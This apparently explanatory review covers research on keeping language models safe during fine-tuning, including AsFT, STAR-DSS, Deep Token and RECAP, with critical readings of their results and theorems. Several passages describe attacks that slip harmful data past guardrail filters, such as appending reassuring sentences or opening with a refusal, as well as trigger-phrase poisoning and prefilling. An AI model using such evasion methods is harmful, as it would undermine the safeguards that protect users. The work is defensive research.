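Researchers disagree about how much safety a model must lose during fine-tuning. Peng's co-author Pin-Yu Chen, with Shen and colleagues (2025), derives theoretical limits on how well a model can keep its safety while gaining new abilities in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. Springer and colleagues go further and call the degradation "unavoidable". Kim and colleagues report a counterexample, at least as measured by refusals. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0.0%.

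### A narrow basin

If direction matters more than distance, a training method could try to restrict the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Yang and colleagues do this with AsFT ("Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning"). They subtract the weights of the original, unaligned model from those of the aligned one and use the result, which they call the alignment direction, as an anchor.

They measured how far they could move three models along the alignment direction, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before safety failed. Llama 2 stayed safe up to 0.1287 in the first direction and 0.0099 in the second, a ratio of 13. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long in the alignment direction and short across it. Plots of random directions had given the impression that the basin was about equally wide all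 round.

AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, ΔW is the change in the weights, C⊥ΔW is the part of that change perpendicular to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can still move the weights across the basin, but doing so increases the loss.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 0 to 20% of the data. On average, 21.52% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.08% after AsFT. Classification accuracy was almost the same, at 83.26% and 83.78%. Adding safe examples, as Peng's team had done, reduced the unsafe share only to 16.16%. AsFT also helped when the task was school mathematics, but 14.4% of answers were still unsafe, down from 56.0%.

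The method clearly worked in these tests, but the explanation for why it worked is less certain. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063. They consider this significant because their "random" directions had a larger cosine, 0.0085. But truly random directions in 7 billion dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.00001, far smaller than either. Almost any update is nearly perpendicular to one chosen direction, so being nearly perpendicular doesn't show that an update is harmful.

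For the same reason, if the anchor is a single direction, the penalty applies to nearly the whole weight change. AsFT might then work mainly by keeping the model close to its starting weights. Yang and colleagues found that penalizing only movement along the alignment direction didn't help, but that is expected if hardly any movement lies along it. A better control would use a random anchor or penalize all movement equally. Kim's distance penalty did penalize all movement equally, with little success, but it was tested on harmless data and in a different training setup, so it doesn't settle whether AsFT works this way.

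Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether the alignment direction is specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This made the mathematics training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping an equally large part in random directions did. When they instead removed those directions from an update from training on a mixture of both, the models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

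## How does Peng's later work keep a model safe during training?

AsFT limits the directions in which fine-tuning can move a model's weights. The method in Peng's second main safety paper, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), instead changes how much the model learns from each part of each training answer. The paper considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. The company wants each model to learn the customer's task and still refuse harmful requests, but the data may include harmful answers, by accident or on purpose.

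### Why filtering isn't enough

The obvious precaution is to run a guardrail model over the data and drop every example it flags as unsafe, which Peng and colleagues call rejection sampling. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on PureBad, a set of harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's safety score on AdvBench from 90.19% to 3.27%. When they filtered the data with IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, the score fell to 79.23%.

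That guardrail missed 3% of the harmful examples. Every example in PureBad is harmful, so the model trained only on the missed examples, which still lowered its safety score by 11 points. Meta's Llama Guard-3-8B missed 18%, and after filtering with it, the model's safety score was only 56.35%.

A filter also has to keep or drop each example whole, even when an answer mixes safe and unsafe text. Peng and colleagues exploited this by adding two reassuring sentences to the end of every harmful answer. This raised Granite Guardian's miss rate from 3% to 34% and lowered the safety score after filtering from 79.23% to 14.81%. The same sentences barely affected Llama Guard, but ending each answer with a short refusal raised the miss rate of its 1-billion-parameter version from 15% to 37%.

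An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found the same weakness by placing a harmful question and answer among school mathematics problems within a single training example. Two other guardrails, from IBM and Google, blocked these mixed examples far less often than the same harmful questions and answers on their own.

### Scoring an answer piece by piece

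Peng and colleagues use the same guardrails, but apply them to unfinished answers. A guardrail model is itself a language model, and it gives its verdict by writing "safe" or "unsafe". Before it does so, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word. The STAR score V turns these two logits into a probability:

V = eˢ / (eˢ + eᵘ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − u))

Here s is the logit for "safe" and u is the logit for "unsafe". V depends only on the difference between them. V is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.88 when s is higher by 2, and 0.12 when s is lower by 2.

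The researchers calculate V for the prompt and the first five tokens of the answer, then the first ten, and so on. Each score depends only on the text up to that point, so reassurance at the end of an answer can't raise the scores of the harmful text before it. On the altered PureBad answers, the average score rose sharply only near the end. When the team put a refusal before each harmful answer instead, the score started high and dropped as the answer turned harmful. On the harmless GSM8K mathematics problems, the score stayed near 1 throughout.

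Peng and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of whether an answer will stay safe if it continues. In practice, the guardrail rates only the text so far, so the score reflects how safe the answer is up to that point more than how safe the rest will be.

### The training loss

STAR-DSS (the last three letters stand for "dynamic safety shaping") uses the score to balance two terms for each token:

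L = V · CE + (1 − V) · λ · KL

CE is the cross-entropy, the −log p that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes, so this term trains the model to copy the training answer. KL is the KL divergence between the new model's next-token predictions and the original model's, so this term trains the new model to keep predicting what the original would. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL term, and Peng and colleagues use 0.5.

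For example, a token might have a KL divergence of 0.4 and a cross-entropy of 2.0, which means the model gave it a probability of about 14%.

- If V = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.82.
- If V = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.38.

The total is smaller because the weighting changed, not because the model did better on the unsafe token. At V = 0.1, the pressure to copy the token is one-ninth as strong, and the pressure to stay close to the original model is nine times as strong.

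Unsafe text therefore stays in the training data, where it helps keep the model safe. The original model would probably refuse at the start of an answer to a harmful request, so the KL term keeps refusals likely for such requests. Rejection sampling loses this benefit by discarding the unsafe text, which is probably why STAR-DSS does better with the same guardrail. The KL term compares predictions rather than weights, so the method doesn't rely on the safety basin.

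The KL term probably helps less later in a harmful answer, because the original model's predictions there depend on the preceding harmful text. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that such text can make an aligned model less likely to refuse, which makes it a poorer guide. Their own method also uses predictions that the original model makes without the prompt.

### Deep Token's fixed schedule

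STAR-DSS builds on an earlier method, Deep Token, from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They had found that harmful fine-tuning does most of its damage to the first few tokens of an answer, where the model begins either to refuse or to comply. Deep Token protects those tokens by multiplying the ordinary learning signal for token t by

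2σ(βₜ · (log p_original − log p_new))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same function as in the STAR score. Before training, the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1. As training makes a token more probable than it was in the original model, the factor shrinks, and it shrinks faster if β is large. The schedule sets β to 0.2 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become about 7.4 times as probable as it was, the factor is 0.04 if it is the third token of the answer and 0.90 if it is the tenth.

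Deep Token uses the same schedule whatever the answer contains. Peng and colleagues defeated it by starting each harmful answer with a refusal longer than five tokens. Models trained on these answers had an AdvBench safety score of 0.96% with Deep Token and 91.92% with STAR-DSS.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, give independent reasons to look beyond an answer's opening tokens. When they excluded the first five tokens of every answer from training, the model became safer but less useful. They also found that fine-tuning pushed some later tokens towards the predictions of a model deliberately made unsafe.

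### Results on a small model

The table shows AdvBench safety scores for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. The original model scored 90.19%.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rejection sampling | Deep Token | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 3.27% | 79.23% | 51.54% | 89.42% |
| Mathematics with 5% harmful | 4.23% | 55.19% | 0.96% | 95.00% |
| All harmful, plus trusted safe data | 68.65% | 99.23% | 98.85% | 99.62% |
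| Mathematics, harmful and safe data (9:1:1) | 89.50% | 94.23% | 77.50% | 97.50% |

Peng and colleagues say that STAR-DSS beats the best alternative by 20.41%. This is the mean of two relative gains over rejection sampling on the all-harmful data. The AdvBench score rises from 79.23% to 89.42%, a relative gain of 12.86%, and the HEx-PHI score rises from 56.36% to 72.12%, a relative gain of 27.96%. The mean gain is about 13 percentage points.

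The all-harmful case is also the least realistic, since a company whose filter rejects 97% of a dataset can turn the job down. The case with 5% harmful data is more like what an honest customer might submit by mistake, and STAR-DSS led by 40 points there. It was also slightly more accurate on the mathematics task, at 36.39% compared with 34.65% for rejection sampling. Peng and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 because it scored best in this setting, which slightly inflates the result. But the values on either side, 0.25 and 1, both gave 94.04%, so the choice hardly affects the comparison.

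When the team added trusted safe data to the all-harmful data, STAR-DSS and rejection sampling differed by only two of AdvBench's 520 requests. A company with a good filter and a good set of safe examples would therefore gain little on this test by switching to STAR-DSS. The company would still need the filter, because safe data alone brought the score to only 68.65%.

Deep Token may be better than its results in the table. Its developers chose their β values for other models. On one of those, Llama-2-7B-Chat, it scored 95.38% with all-harmful data, compared with 99.81% for STAR-DSS. In Peng's experiment with 5% harmful data, Deep Token reduced mathematics accuracy to 12.36%, from 32.98% with ordinary fine-tuning, but An and colleagues found losses of less than 4 points when they trained three larger models on mathematics mixed with harmful text.

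### Other models, guardrails and attacks

Peng and colleagues repeated the all-harmful test on six models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, each with 1 to 8 billion weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score was 99.81% both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with STAR-DSS. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 73.65% to 86.15%. A penalty for departing from the original model can't by itself explain that increase.

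STAR-DSS also worked with all four guardrails the team tried.

| Guardrail | Miss rate on PureBad | AdvBench safety score with STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 89.42% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 85.58% |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 87.88% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 90.19% |

Peng and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that safety correlates with the guardrail's miss rate. The guardrail with the highest miss rate gave the best result, and the largest drop they report, 3.84 points, is between two guardrails with the same miss rate. The method therefore looks less sensitive to the choice of guardrail than they claim, at least on this dataset. This may be because the miss rate describes verdicts on whole answers, while STAR-DSS uses scores for partial ones.

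The company has to calculate the scores only once, before training. On a machine with eight Nvidia A40 processors, scoring 100 PureBad examples took 0.43 minutes with the smallest Granite guardrail and 1.38 minutes with the 8-billion-weight version. At these rates, 10,000 examples would take between 43 minutes and 2.3 hours. Scoring after every token instead of every five raised the safety score from 82.88% to 86.92% in a test with the reassuring sentences, but it took more than four times as long with the small guardrail.

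With its usual settings, STAR-DSS scored 84.62% against those sentences, compared with 14.81% for rejection sampling. In another attack, where the harmful training requests contained a trigger phrase, STAR-DSS scored 98.85% for safety, compared with 38.08% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method was much weaker against prefilling, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A model trained with STAR-DSS and safe data scored 44.42%, up from the original model's 13.27%, but still gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

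### An independent test

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, compared STAR-DSS with a defence of their own. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the sentiment of sentences, with harmful examples making up 0 to 20% of the data. On average, the model gave unsafe answers to 11.54% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.52% after STAR-DSS.

STAR-DSS also made the model worse at its task. Accuracy fell from 92.39% to 85.48%, while another existing defence, BDS, kept accuracy at 91.79% and the model almost as safe. On Mistral-7B, STAR-DSS reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 60.78%. These drops conflict with Peng's claim that the method preserves capability, although the effect depends on the task. On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose slightly, from 72.10% to 73.70%.

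Llama's accuracy on the sentiment task fell by almost 8 points even when the data contained nothing harmful. This is odd because STAR-DSS should be almost identical to ordinary fine-tuning when every score is close to 1. The guardrail may have given lower scores to these very short answers, or the settings may not have suited the method, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

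### What the theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues support STAR-DSS with a theorem that limits how harmful the new model can be:

Harm(new) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ

Harm is the probability that a model's answer is harmful, ε is the average KL divergence between the two models' complete answers, and δ is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate for a short piece of text.

The theorem is correct but says almost nothing about STAR-DSS. One step in the proof, Lemma 4, already shows that

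Harm(new) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε)

This limit is tighter and holds for any two models, regardless of training method. It follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a small KL divergence. Adding δ only loosens the limit.

Even without δ, the limit is useful only when ε is tiny. If ε is 0.02, then √(2ε) is 0.2, so the share of harmful answers could rise by 20 percentage points. Because ε adds up over all the tokens in an answer, an answer of 200 tokens would reach 0.02 with an average divergence of just 0.0001 per token. (The derivation actually gives √(ε/2), which would halve the 20 points to 10, but the team chose the looser form for tidiness.)

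STAR-DSS would have a guarantee of its own if its loss forced ε to be small. Lemma 2 tries to establish this:

ε ≤ (average loss) / (λ × the smallest value of 1 − V)

If one piece of text has a score of 0.99, the right-hand side is 200 times the average loss, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 1. The lemma's guarantee is therefore weakest for harmless data, where STAR-DSS is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning. This is a gap, because harmless data can damage safety too. The lemma also treats the divergence on the training answers as if it were the divergence on answers the new model writes itself.

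Peng and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that a stronger KL penalty tightens the limit on harm. But in their experiment with 5% harmful data, raising the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.5 to 2 lowered the safety score from 95.00% to 82.12%.

### Who can use it

Like a guardrail filter, STAR-DSS works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. In Peng and colleagues' conference slides, the service provider runs the training, but people who train open-weight models themselves can skip STAR-DSS.

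For this reason, Hossain and colleagues focused TamperBench on defences that developers build into a model before releasing it. TamperBench therefore doesn't test STAR-DSS, but it shows how hard it is to keep a model safe without control over the training. The team tested seven built-in defences on three models with 8 billion weights each, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

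### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a bad start to that thinking can lead them to an unsafe answer. In work at Meta, Peng, Chen and colleagues (*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, 2025) made several models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The safety score of one 32-billion-weight model fell from 72.20% to 35.14%.

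Their method, RECAP, trains models to recover from a bad start to their reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with unsafe text for some harmful requests and with overcautious text for some harmless ones. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to abandon the bad start to earn a high reward.

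Compared with the same training without these inserted starts, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and mathematical ability did not decline. The team trained only two models, an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 14-billion-weight Qwen, which had both learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. Both started with weak safety alignment, so the gains may be smaller for a model that already reliably refuses harmful requests.
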